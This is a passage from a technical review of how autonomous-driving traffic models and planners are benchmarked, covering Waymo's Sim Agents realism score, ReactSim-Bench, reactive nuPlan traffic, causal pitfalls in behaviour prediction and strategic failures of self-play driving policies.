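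An entrant's model receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic. It then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, each time for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene, up to 128 of them. It has to repeat the simulation because a log contains only one future for each scene, and a good model may well simulate a different one. The benchmark therefore measures how probable the recorded future is, given the simulated ones.

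It does so feature by feature. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the page with the current rules, groups the features into motion (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning), interaction (collisions, time to collision and distance to the nearest object) and the map (leaving the road, distance to its edge and, since 2025, running red lights). For each road user, the scoring software sorts the simulated values of a feature into a histogram and looks up the bin that contains the recorded value. If a car in the log was doing 22 m/s and 30 per cent of its simulated speeds fall into the same bin, the likelihood at that moment is 0.3. The likelihoods p at the T recorded moments are combined into

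feature score = exp[(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)]

Each feature's score is the geometric mean of its likelihoods over time, so likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.1 at two moments give a score of 0.2. A weighted average of the feature scores gives a single realism score.

The scoring rewards variety, and Montali and colleagues found that a model scored 11 per cent higher with 32 different futures per scene than with 32 copies of its most probable one. This matters when choosing a traffic model by its published score, because that score describes a model that draws its movements at random. Hagedorn and colleagues, as described above, run SMART in nuPlan with only the most probable movement, so SMART's published realism score doesn't apply to that use.

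In the 2023 version, cars that held their speed and heading scored 0.287, and the winning entry scored 0.645. Copying the recorded future 32 times scored 0.722, which served as a practical ceiling. Even a perfect copy scores below 1 because the histograms pool all moments of a simulation, which spreads the values over several bins. Waymo has since changed the features, so these scores can't be compared with recent ones.

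There is no formal challenge in 2026, but according to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the leaderboards remain open. The top scores are now almost level. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model, between 0.7846 and 0.7864 for five rivals, and 0.7814 for SMART. These differences are too small to justify choosing one traffic model over another. One of the five rivals, the model from *RLFTSim* (2026), was trained with the challenge's score as its reward, so the score is no longer an independent check on that model.

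### What the realism score rewards

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Daphne Cornelisse points out that collisions and leaving the road now make up half of the score, and that each counts only as having happened or not. Perfect copies of the log scored 0.82 on a cleaned set of scenes. When she added one collision to each of the 32 simulations, the score fell to 0.57. When she instead added a collision at every moment of a single simulation, the score hardly changed from 0.82.

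Errors in the recordings make this worse. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2 per cent of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road. Cornelisse considers almost all the collisions labelling errors, since the data show ordinary driving. She also scored an imaginary driver who follows every recorded path exactly but never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. A model at the top of the leaderboard may be gaining points by reproducing labelling errors.

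A more serious problem for a validator is that the score mostly ignores timing, which is needed to judge whether one car reacted to another. Suppose car B slows down for two seconds and then regains its speed. Its speed and acceleration scores are the same whether it slows as the ego vehicle merges or four seconds later, when braking no longer helps. The interaction features may capture some of the difference, but they are also pooled over time.

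A policy with a higher realism score can also drive worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a fine-tuned version of SMART with policies trained by self-play. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best self-play policies, but it collided more and completed fewer of its tasks. Realistic road users need not drive well, so the score can't be used to judge how a simulated car will cope in a difficult merge.

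The most realistic model is not always the most useful one. The model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lets a tester adjust how road users behave, and scores 0.7145. According to the paper, models without such controls dominate the top of the leaderboard. A tester who needs an aggressive B behind the merge may reasonably accept the lower score.

### When the traffic model also drives the ego vehicle

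In the Sim Agents Challenge, the entrant simulates the ego vehicle as well as the other road users. The benchmark therefore doesn't test these road users with a separate driving policy, as a validator will.

As a partial safeguard, the rules require the ego vehicle's movements to be computed separately from everyone else's at each step, based on what has happened so far. Waymo requires this so that the traffic could "in principle" be used with new versions of its driving software. But both parts of the model can come from the same training and so share the same tendencies. If the model's version of the ego vehicle always hangs back at a merge, its version of B never has to respond to a car that pushes in.

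Letting an entrant control both the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic can hide the failures a validator is looking for. One entrant in 2023 simulated many futures and discarded those with collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this may remove collisions that the ego vehicle caused, which would make its driving look better than it is. They suggest testing traffic models with a held-out driving policy that the entrant does not control.

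### ReactSim-Bench

Zhang and colleagues built such a test three years later with ReactSim-Bench, where the ego vehicle follows an independent path that departs from the log. The meaning of its results depends on how they made the scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues began with nuPlan scenes in which other vehicles were close enough to interact with the ego vehicle. For each scene, they ran a learned planner 16 times, without giving it the route and with extra randomness, to get a variety of paths. Automatic rules then removed paths that stayed too close to the log, left the road, were physically impossible, involved too little interaction, or ran into stationary or slow vehicles. People checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene.

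This produced 2,636 scenarios. In 937 of them, the ego vehicle roughly follows the recorded path but at a different speed, or stops. In 900 it is offset sideways from that path, for example because it changes lanes or merges at another point, and in 799 it goes in a different direction, such as turning where the human went straight on. In log replay, the time to collision drops below half a second in 98 per cent of the scenarios. This figure, like the 83 per cent collision rate mentioned earlier, is high because the search deliberately looked for conflict.

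The traffic model then simulates eight seconds and receives the ego vehicle's movements only as they happen. A collision counts against a simulated vehicle if its front hits the ego vehicle, if the ego vehicle is standing still, or if the simulated vehicle has left the road. It doesn't count if the simulated vehicle is standing still or if the ego vehicle hits it from behind.

The table compares this test with one in which the model controls every road user, as in the Sim Agents Challenge. MTR was originally a motion prediction method, CTG and VBD are diffusion models, and CATK and TrajTok refine SMART.

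| Traffic model | At-fault collisions per scenario, independent ego path | At-fault collisions per scenario, model drives everyone | Average distance from the log, model drives everyone | Steps with acceleration or braking above 6 m/s², independent ego path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.98 | – | – | 0.2% |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.25 | 1.94 m | 10.9% |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.082 | 1.16 m | 0.01% |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.078 | 2.55 m | 0.6% |
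| CATK | 0.143 | 0.0095 | 0.80 m | 10.3% |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.0125 | 0.80 m | 9.7% |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.0099 | 0.83 m | 3.2% |

Across all scenarios, there were 33 collisions when SMART drove every road user and 374 when it didn't. From the first figure alone, one would expect SMART's cars to avoid the ego vehicle almost perfectly.

CATK is SMART with further training on its own simulated scenes. This training made it more realistic and reduced its collisions from 33 to 25 when it controlled every road user. When the ego vehicle followed an independent path, CATK had 376 collisions and SMART had 374. A difference of two collisions in 2,636 scenarios is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' description of CATK as slightly worse at reacting. It is safer to conclude that CATK became more realistic without getting better at reacting. The extra training may be the reason, because CATK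 controlled every car in those scenes and so got no practice with a driver unlike itself.

In one scenario, the ego vehicle joins a main road from a slip road earlier than the human driver did, much as in the merge with car B. When CTG simulates the following car, it stays close to its recorded motion and hits the ego vehicle. With CATK, the car brakes too little and also hits the ego vehicle. With TrajTok, it brakes in time. CATK's failure would be easy to miss at a quick look because the car does respond.

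The last column of the table shows that about a tenth of SMART's and CATK's steps involve speeding up or braking at more than 6 m/s², compared with 0.2 per cent in the recordings. Some of this is probably jitter from stringing together ready-made movements. But if a simulated car avoids a collision by braking that hard, a tester shouldn't count the avoided collision in the policy's favour.

### Safe reactions and human reactions

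ReactSim-Bench measures whether reactions are safe and legal, but not whether people would have reacted the same way. A model whose cars all braked gently to a halt whenever the ego vehicle came near would do well on most of its measures, because the benchmark doesn't count collisions with stationary vehicles against the model and doesn't measure progress. Such traffic would be useless for detecting a policy that forces its way in front of other cars. The benchmark's ego vehicle also keeps to its path whatever happens, so some collisions would not occur with a policy that brakes.

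How often a traffic model replans raises the same issue. SMART and related models can predict several steps at once and execute them all before replanning. In the main results, every model replanned twice a second. Replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions because the simulated cars reacted sooner to the ego vehicle, although for some models the accumulated prediction errors outweighed this benefit. In the Sim Agents Challenge, frequent replanning tends to lower scores, because the model drives every road user and replanning adds prediction errors while providing little new information. One of Montali and colleagues' baseline models scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second and only 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second.

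Tuning the replanning rate for realism may therefore produce simulated drivers that replan too rarely, while tuning it for the fewest collisions could produce drivers that react faster than people. For a merge, it makes more sense to choose a rate that gives B a human reaction time of around a second.

Other developers have also tested their traffic with an outside planner, but their results are hard to compare. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues gave control of the ego vehicle to a separate planner, AutoWorld's simulated vehicles spent about 13 per cent of the time off the road, up from 6 per cent when the model drove every vehicle. They also tested Nexus, the diffusion model on which nuPlan-R's agents are based, and report rates of collision with the ego vehicle of 35 per cent with one planner and 38 per cent with another. Peng and colleagues report 1.75 per cent for Nexus in their own tests.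 The planners, scenes and update rates differ, and probably the counting methods too, so a collision rate from a developer's own test is of little use to a validator who can't reproduce the set-up.

Peng and colleagues also compared the distribution of times to collision in simulated and recorded traffic. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, their learned agents scored 0.015 and IDM cars 0.062. IDM cars collided with each other less often than the learned agents did, but more often with the ego vehicle (2.3 against 1.5 per cent). These results are good evidence that the learned agents keep more natural distances. But a match over all traffic can hide a poor response to abrupt merges, which are too rare to affect the distribution much.

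### Observing a merge and causing one

A traffic model learns from logs how a driver behaves when another car merges. Even with unlimited data, this can differ from how the driver would behave if the policy were made to merge, which is what a validator needs to know. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that feeding an action into a predictive model does not by itself establish how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

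The problem first became prominent in the design of planners. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes models that answer the query "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Developers train them on recorded scenes by supplying the ego vehicle's actual future path and having the model predict everyone else's. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that these models answer a different query. In the notation of causal theory, they estimate

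P(B yields | ego merges)

when the planner needs

P(B yields | do(ego merges))

The "do" means that someone makes the ego vehicle merge regardless of what B is doing. In the earlier example, half of all drivers would make room, and people merged only in front of those drivers, so the first probability is 1 and the second is 0.5.

Tang and colleagues demonstrate the gap with two simulated cars heading for the same crossing point, each 15 metres away. The human drives at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s, so the human would arrive first and has priority. But the robot car accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. It would reach the crossing point after 1.75 seconds, while the human would take 1.88 seconds at a steady 8 m/s.

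One experiment simulated how a human driver responds to a robot car that accelerates towards a crossing. In the cases where a robot car driven like a human happened to follow this path, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. In 10,000 runs where the robot car was forced to follow the path, the human sometimes didn't yield and braked much later when yielding, and the cars sometimes collided. The results differ because a robot car driven like a human accelerates towards the crossing only if the other car is already slowing down, so selecting the cases in which it accelerates also selects the humans who yield.

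A prediction model can wrongly use the ego vehicle's later movements to predict what other road users do earlier. Tang and colleagues tested for this error in Trajectron++, a published model, using recordings from nuScenes. They divided the ego vehicle's next six seconds into three parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of other road users over the first two seconds. The second and third parts should contribute nothing, because they come after the period being predicted, but each contributed about a third as much as the first. When Tang and colleagues blocked the connection responsible, the later parts' contribution fell to zero.

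The absolute effect was small, about a centimetre of position error on average, but Tang and colleagues expect it to matter mostly in the few scenes with close interaction. They also found that the faulty model scores better on ordinary accuracy tests, so a benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict logs will tend to select it. Knowing the ego vehicle's future improved one measure of accuracy by 13 per cent with the faulty connection and only 5 per cent without it.

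Traffic models that move one step at a time and receive only the ego vehicle's past, as ReactSim-Bench requires, cannot react to what the ego vehicle has yet to do. A tester can check any other model by running two simulations with the same random numbers. The ego vehicle behaves identically for the first three seconds, then merges in only one of them. Another simulated vehicle must also behave identically in both runs for those three seconds. If it doesn't, the model is using information that a real driver would not have.

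### Cues missing from the logs

A model that receives only past data can still get the cause of a driver's reaction wrong, because a log leaves out some of what drivers responded to. Before merging, people often signal, make eye contact or get a wave from the other driver. These cues make the other driver more likely to yield and the merging driver more likely to go. If the log contains only positions and speeds, a model will treat the merge itself as the cause of the yielding.

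Suppose that drivers yield in 90 per cent of cases after a clear signal and in 40 per cent without one, and that nine in ten merging drivers signal. Drivers in the logs will then yield in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, or 85 per cent of merges. A traffic model that fits these logs perfectly makes the simulated driver yield to the policy 85 per cent of the time. If the policy never signals, the true figure is 40 per cent. More logs of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty in the model's estimate without correcting the error.

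Pourkeshavarz and colleagues point out that most traffic models receive only boxes for vehicles and lines for roads, which leaves out surroundings that affect how people drive. For example, a driver may slow down near a blind junction because a building blocks the view. A model that receives no data about the building can learn that drivers slow down there, but not why. AutoWorld adds lidar data, which capture the shape of the surroundings. In the nuPlan scenes with the most hidden road users, a model without lidar had a collision rate of 58 per cent, a similar model with lidar 43 per cent and AutoWorld 15 per cent. AutoWorld differs in other ways too, so lidar alone does not account for its result. Lidar also cannot record a person's glance or wave.

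### What would count as ground truth

To learn how drivers react to a merge, researchers have to make a car merge for reasons unrelated to the other driver and record that driver's response. Comparing the braking and reaction times from such trials with those of simulated drivers would directly test a traffic model.

Very few trials of this kind exist. Sadigh and colleagues' experiment qualifies because the researchers decided when the robot car would cut in, but it involved only ten people in a driving simulator. Trautman's runs with pedestrians in the university dining hall also qualify. Tang and colleagues call such experiments on real roads expensive and dangerous, and they certainly are for the close merges where the answer matters most.

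Logs from self-driving vehicles could fill part of the gap, because a policy acts only on its recorded inputs, whereas a human driver may merge because of a glance that no sensor recorded. If the software sometimes chose at random between two equally safe moments to merge, any systematic difference in how others responded would be an effect of that choice. Robotaxi companies have enough mileage to do this. Baidu's fleet had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously by October 2026. But *Apollo World* tests the reactions of its road users only against replay, and its reported realism score of 0.75 measures resemblance to recorded driving.

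The log is a fair guide to how road users would react only for the first second or so after the ego vehicle departs from it. Beyond that, researchers have relied on human judgement, as in *ReactDrive*. Its judges preferred its videos to those of other models for how the traffic reacted, but their preference was strongest when they rated the videos overall, so image quality may have influenced their view of the reactions. Even a careful judge can only say whether a reaction looks plausible, and braking and accelerating may both look plausible in the same situation.

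Without better data, a tester can check a traffic model for reactions that are clearly wrong. When the ego vehicle follows its recorded path, other road users should do roughly what they did in the log. If the ego vehicle then merges a little closer to B in each successive run, B should brake harder on average. B should not brake before the merge is visible, or more sharply than a car can. A model that fails these checks is unsuitable for testing merges, however high its realism score. If a model passes, the tester still doesn't know how often real drivers would respond as it does, and should therefore report a range when the result depends on whether B is cautious or aggressive.

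## How planner scores change when traffic reacts

Nobody has measured how drivers respond to a merge well enough to establish which traffic model is correct. Testers can instead run the same planners in several kinds of traffic and see which results stay the same. Several groups have published such comparisons since October 2025.

### Thirteen planners in three kinds of traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues made the broadest comparison, in nuPlan. They tested 13 published planners on 1,090 ordinary scenarios from the Val14 benchmark, which takes up to 100 examples of each of 14 scenario types, and on 280 hard scenarios from Test14-hard. They used the trained versions that the planners' developers had released. They count 14 planners because they also ran the recorded human path as if it were one.

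| Planner | Ordinary, replay | Ordinary, IDM | Ordinary, SMART | Hard, IDM | Hard, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 94 | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PlanTF | 85 | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| Urban Driver | 53 | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| Recorded human path | 94 | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that simulates 15 candidate paths along its lane and drives the one with the best score. PlanTF and Urban Driver learned to imitate human drivers. CaRL learned by trial and error in nuPlan's own simulator, among IDM cars.

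Replacing IDM cars with SMART cars lowered almost every score on the ordinary scenarios. The six imitation-trained planners lost 5.2 points on average, the four hybrids of learning and rules lost 3.3, and the two rule-based planners lost 2. On the hard scenarios, the same three groups lost 2.8, 4.8 and 4.5 points, respectively. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation-trained planners deteriorate in simple scenes and rule-based ones in difficult scenes.

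The groups are too small to support that. The rule-based average on the ordinary scenarios covers just two planners. PDM-Closed lost 4 points, and a planner that applies the IDM formula to the ego vehicle lost none. On the hard scenarios, PDM-Closed lost 2 points and the IDM planner lost 7, so only the IDM planner fits the pattern.

In Hagedorn and colleagues' results for the ordinary scenarios, the planners rank almost the same with IDM traffic as with SMART traffic, although they also write that IDM traffic distorts planner rankings. The rank correlation between the 13 planners' IDM and SMART scores is 0.99. Only one pair changes order. GC-PGP, an imitation-trained planner, scored one point higher than PDM-Open with IDM and three points lower with SMART. Even the replay scores have a rank correlation of 0.96 with the SMART scores.

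The replay column is less reliable than the other two because Hagedorn and colleagues took it from earlier papers and ran only the reactive tests themselves. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Urban Driver at 69 in replay and 64 with IDM on the same benchmark, compared with 53 and 51 in the table. The scores probably come from different versions of the planner with the same name. The discrepancy is larger than any difference in the table between Urban Driver's scores in different traffic.

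### Why totals fall while lane changes improve

IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early, which makes most driving easier. With SMART cars, the planners' scores fell most for time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions. Their scores for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit hardly changed, since these depend less on what other drivers do.

In scenes with several lanes, such as lane changes, turns and pick-up zones, scores fell less or rose. IDM cars ignore a vehicle in the next lane until it enters theirs and then brake violently, whereas a SMART car can respond while the ego vehicle is still moving across. The effect was largest when the IDM planner drove among IDM cars, because neither reacted to the other until they shared a lane. Switching that planner to SMART traffic raised its score by up to 12 per cent in some scenario types.

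These gains don't show in the overall score because it averages all 14 types. If scores rose by 3 points in four types and fell by 8 in the other ten, the average would drop by almost 5.

Hagedorn and colleagues infer that many planners interact better than their IDM scores suggest. That is plausible where a planner failed because an IDM car didn't respond to it. But planners could also score higher among SMART cars because those cars make more room than human drivers would, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

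Part of the fall may come from the scoring formula. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that some of the measures in such benchmarks reward staying close to the human's recorded drive, which becomes harder as traffic becomes more reactive, however well the planner drives. This objection applies to nuPlan's progress term, which compares the planner's distance with the human's. Suppose the human covered 120 metres because a gap opened in the log. In SMART traffic the gap stays closed, and the planner sensibly waits and covers 60 metres. Its progress is 0.5, which lowers its score by 5 × 0.5 / 16, or about 0.16, out of a maximum of 1. If it covers less than 24 metres, it scores zero for the whole scenario.

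### The recorded human in reactive traffic

The recorded human path scored 94 in replay, 80 with IDM and 76 with SMART. CaRL scored 90 in SMART traffic, but that does not mean it drives better than a person.

The human driver made every decision in response to the traffic in the log. When a traffic model makes the other cars behave differently, the recorded ego vehicle cannot adapt, so it can cause the same kind of collision that a replayed car causes in ordinary log replay. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle drove at 8.5 m/s and a replayed car 12 metres behind ran into it at 10 m/s. If the ego vehicle is instead replayed at 10 m/s, and the simulated car 12 metres ahead drives at 8.5 m/s rather than its logged 10 m/s, the ego vehicle hits that car after the same eight seconds, although the human driver would have eased off the accelerator.

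nuPlan's fault rule makes this version more costly, because it does not excuse the ego vehicle for running into the car in front. If scenarios that dropped to zero caused the whole fall from 94 to 76, they would amount to about one in five.

Replaying a human's recorded drive in reactive traffic is therefore not a valid test of the human driver, and the resulting score is not an upper limit for planners. For the same reason, a developer who compares two software versions in reactive traffic has to let both drive live, rather than replay the old version's drive and run only the new version live.

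The human's score does have a use, as a rough gauge of how far the simulated traffic has departed from the log.

### Dense lane changes

Hagedorn and colleagues also used 30 lane-change scenarios from interPlan, a benchmark that adds vehicles to real nuPlan scenes. Ten scenarios each have low, medium and high traffic density. Each cell in the table gives the score with IDM and then with SMART.

| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density | Average |
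|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 | 56 → 49 |
| PlanCNN | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 | 58 → 23 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 | 62 → 54 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 | 26 → 29 |

The study's most striking results are in the high-density column. CaRL, which had the highest SMART scores on the ordinary and hard scenarios, lost more than half its score, and PlanCNN, an imitation-trained planner, failed every scenario. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners fail abruptly beyond their limits, while rule-based planners degrade gradually, for instance by not changing lanes.

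Ten scenarios are very few for such a conclusion. A single at-fault collision can lower the score by up to 10 points, so CaRL's fall equals roughly four more failures. If CaRL passed seven scenarios with IDM and three with SMART, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.18, which is compatible with chance. PlanCNN's fall, from about six passes to none, would give p = 0.01 and is harder to attribute to chance. Over all 30 scenarios, CaRL lost 7 points and PDM-Closed lost 8, while Diffusion Planner, which is also learned, improved slightly.

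Hagedorn and colleagues give no error bars, and repeated runs would not have helped, because SMART was deterministic. They trained SMART on nuPlan recordings, which were also used to train most of the learned planners, so the simulated cars may drive much like the cars in those planners' training data. interPlan adds cars that were not in the recordings, so its densest scenes may differ as much from SMART's training data as from the planners', and SMART could have caused some of the failures attributed to the planners.

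CaRL's result is still a useful warning because CaRL trained among IDM cars. A planner's good score in the traffic it trained in is weak evidence of how well it will perform in any other traffic.

### Two learned traffic models with opposite results

A month later, Peng and colleagues published nuPlan-R, in which a diffusion model moves the cars ranked most relevant to the ego vehicle and the other cars follow their logged paths. They tested eight planners and the recorded human path on Test14-hard and a random selection of scenarios.

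In contrast, Peng and colleagues found that four of the five learned planners scored higher in nuPlan-R than with IDM. On the hard scenarios, PlanTF gained 13 points. The rule-based PDM-Closed lost 8 points, and PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed, lost 9. They conclude that IDM's simple behaviour had helped rule-based planners, and that more realistic traffic shows the strengths of learned ones.

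The next table compares these Test14-hard results with SMART scores from Hagedorn and colleagues and replay scores from *Driving is a Game*. The IDM column comes from Peng and colleagues.

| Planner | Replay | nuPlan-R | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65 | 67 | 75 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66 | 67 | 76 | 72 |
| PlanTF | 70 | 73 | 60 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76 | 76 | 69 | 63 |
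| Recorded human path | – | 86 | 69 | 64 |

Diffusion Planner scores higher than PDM-Closed in replay and nuPlan-R, but lower with IDM or SMART traffic. The learned traffic models, nuPlan-R and SMART, are both more realistic than IDM by their developers' measures, yet Diffusion Planner leads by about 10 points with nuPlan-R and trails by about 10 with SMART.

All four planners' nuPlan-R scores are within 4 points of their replay scores, and within one point on the random scenarios. On those scenarios, the recorded human path scored 94 with nuPlan-R and 76 with IDM. nuPlan-R's traffic therefore seems to stay close to the log, as expected if most cars replay it.

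The human driver's high score may show that nuPlan-R's traffic is realistic, or only that it stays close to the recording. Realistic traffic should behave roughly as recorded when the ego vehicle does, but pure replay matches the recording perfectly without reacting to anything. A planner that departs from the log would distinguish the two, and nuPlan-R gives one such planner, PDM-Closed, nearly the same score as replay does. Much of what Peng and colleagues present as the effect of realistic reactions may therefore come from moving back towards replay, where imitation-trained planners meet the traffic they learned from.

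Test14-hard is also biased against PDM-Closed, because it consists of the 20 scenarios of each type, out of 100 tested, on which PDM-Closed scored lowest.

nuPlan-R adds two measures that are useful with any kind of traffic. The success rate is the share of scenarios with a score above zero, so it separates disasters from mediocre driving. The all-core pass rate is the share in which every core measure, such as safety, comfort and efficiency, exceeds 0.5. On the hard scenarios, PDM-Closed had a success rate of 81 per cent and an all-core pass rate of 47 per cent, while PlanTF had 79 and 67 per cent. PDM-Closed avoided disaster about as often as PlanTF but was much less likely to drive acceptably in every respect. That difference matters to a validator, and the average score mostly hides it.

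### Self-play policies among replayed and reactive cars

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* scores its policies in two settings, "human-replay" and "IDM". "Human-replay" is ordinary log replay, though the name can misleadingly suggest that a human takes part. "IDM" is reactive simulation with IDM cars.

The paper compares policies trained purely by self-play with policies that were also penalized for straying from a small sample of human driving. The results below come from the 200 most interactive of 10,000 held-out scenes, with ten runs per scene. The score is the share of runs in which the policy reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

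| Human data in training | Score, replay | Score, IDM | At-fault collisions, replay | At-fault collisions, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.908 | 0.893 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.931 | 0.890 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.935 | 0.890 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.949 | 0.908 | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Half an hour of human data clearly helped in replay. It did not improve the score with IDM, although collisions of all kinds fell from 7.6 to 5.6 per cent. The remaining failures, in which the policy left the road or did not arrive in time, must have risen from about 3 to about 5 per cent. The policies with human data drive more slowly, so some may have run out of time behind IDM cars.

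The gain may be larger in replay partly because policies that use human data drift less from the human's logged position. On a bigger set of scenes, the pure self-play policy was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind that position, while a policy that used human data was off by 5.6 metres. A policy that keeps the human's timing stays in the space that the replayed traffic left for the human, which would improve its replay score even if it were no better at dealing with people.

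The paper reports a standard error of about 0.006 for the scores, which is what 2,000 independent runs would produce. Ten runs of the same scene are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

Replay was far harsher in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs five planners against eight kinds of traffic. On 1,000 interactive scenes, one self-play planner caused at-fault collisions in 0.5 per cent of runs among copies of itself, 4.0 per cent with IDM, 4.6 per cent with SMART and 21.2 per cent in replay, where the other drivers never respond. Its developers could have reported any of these figures as its collision rate.

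Cautious traffic was harder than IDM traffic. PDM-Closed reached its goal in 25 per cent of the interactive scenes with IDM but in only 9 per cent among self-play drivers set to be cautious. These drivers wait at junctions and block the way, and PDM-Closed cannot change lanes to get round them. The change in traffic also reversed the planners' ranking on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, where PDM-Closed led the self-play planner by 64 to 58 with IDM but trailed it by 48 to 52 among cautious drivers. The self-play planner's scores varied by less than 2 points between training runs, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the reversal.

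### Which rankings and scores carry over

Planners whose scores differ widely in ordinary driving usually keep their order when the traffic changes. PDM-Closed scores higher than Urban Driver in all three modes of Hagedorn and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues also found the same order of policies in replay and reactive traffic, although they could not distinguish between policies ranked next to each other.

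Rankings are less dependable when planners' scores are close. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five learned planners in Waymax. SMART, used as a planner, ranked second with IDM, with a collision rate of 2.4 per cent, and fourth in replay, with 4.3 per cent. The rates of three of the other planners changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The planners' order can also reverse in scenes that require negotiation, where a validator most needs it to be right. *Driving is a Game* compares SPDM, which assumes all other cars will hold their speed, with BIBeR, which repeatedly works out how each car would respond to the others' plans. On interPlan's 30 lane changes, SPDM led by 84 to 81 in IDM traffic, but BIBeR led by 70 to 63 in SMART traffic. Constant speed is a good guess for IDM cars, so a planner gains little in IDM traffic by anticipating responses. The 7-point gap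 with SMART corresponds to only about two scenarios, but the reversal is in the expected direction.

An absolute score is meaningful only for the traffic in which it was measured. On Test14-hard, with a pass mark of 70, PDM-Closed would fail in replay and nuPlan-R but pass with IDM and SMART. A developer who changes the traffic model therefore has to rerun the old software as well as the new to compare them.

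None of these studies compares replay or reactive scores with how the same planners drive on real roads. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* calls the transfer from its two settings to the road "an open question". Agreement between replay and reactive scores would not show that either predicts real driving, because both modes can share an error, such as the failure to account for indicators described above.

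## Testing for strategic failures

An average over thousands of scenarios can hide a strategic failure because in most scenarios nobody has to give way. CaRL's trouble with dense lane changes was hidden in this way. To find such failures, a tester has to set up encounters in which someone must give way, then change what the other driver does while keeping the policy and the starting positions the same.

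| Failure | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on others to yield | Repeat each merge with a driver who yields, one who holds their speed and one who closes the gap | The policy succeeds only with the driver who yields |
| Caution that others exploit | Send a stream of road users who go first whenever the ego vehicle slows | The ego vehicle keeps waiting although usable gaps go by |
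| Standoff | Narrow the road and add an oncoming car that moves only after the ego vehicle does | Neither car has moved after a minute |
| Copies of one policy meeting | Let two copies meet, then replace one of them with a different driver | The outcome gets worse with the replacement |

### Two copies at a junction

In the clearest example so far, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, researchers at the University of Tartu built 63 scenarios in which two copies of their self-play policy approach a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. They treat every stop line as a give-way line, so the car on the main road has priority. Both cars start from positions where they would collide if they held their speed.

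None of the runs ended in a collision, but the policy respected priority in only 26 of the 63 scenarios, about as often as expected by chance. In the other 59 per cent, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, which car went first changed in only one scenario, where the side-road car now correctly gave way. The tests therefore provide no evidence that the policy uses stop lines. Its training gave it no incentive to use them, because the rewards for progress and penalties for collisions were the same whichever car had priority.

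A tester who counted only collisions would have found nothing wrong. Whenever one copy wrongly pulled out of the side road, the other compensated by slowing down, because both had learned the same way of settling who goes first. A human driver on the main road would not expect to have to slow down.

It is unclear how many of the 37 wrong decisions would lead to a crash with a human driver, since the side-road car might still brake if the main-road car kept coming. To find out, a tester can replace the copy on the main road with a car that holds its speed, and then with one that brakes after a one-second delay. It is also worth recording which car had priority and which went first in every run, because this reveals the fault even when there is no collision.

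The policy's results in CARLA, where the other cars are not copies of it, suggest that the fault matters. The researchers watched 117 recordings in which the policy broke the rules at a stop sign. In 62 per cent, no one was at the junction to give way to. In 24 per cent, the policy yielded but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14 per cent, or about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The researchers also describe 15 collisions with other vehicles, two of which happened because the policy did not yield at a four-way stop.

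Copies of a policy can share other habits that work poorly with human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* warns that self-play can produce effective but "alien" conventions. Its policy trained without human data was tested on 10,000 held-out scenes and collided in 1.0 per cent of them when driving among copies of itself, and in 2.7 per cent in log replay. Some of the extra collisions are replay artefacts, but at-fault collisions alone came to 2.1 per cent.

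### Taking the courtesy away

One traffic model is not enough to test a merge, because a policy can exploit the courtesy of that model's simulated drivers. If they always make room, pushing in has no penalty, and developers who tune the policy in this traffic will tend to make it push in more.

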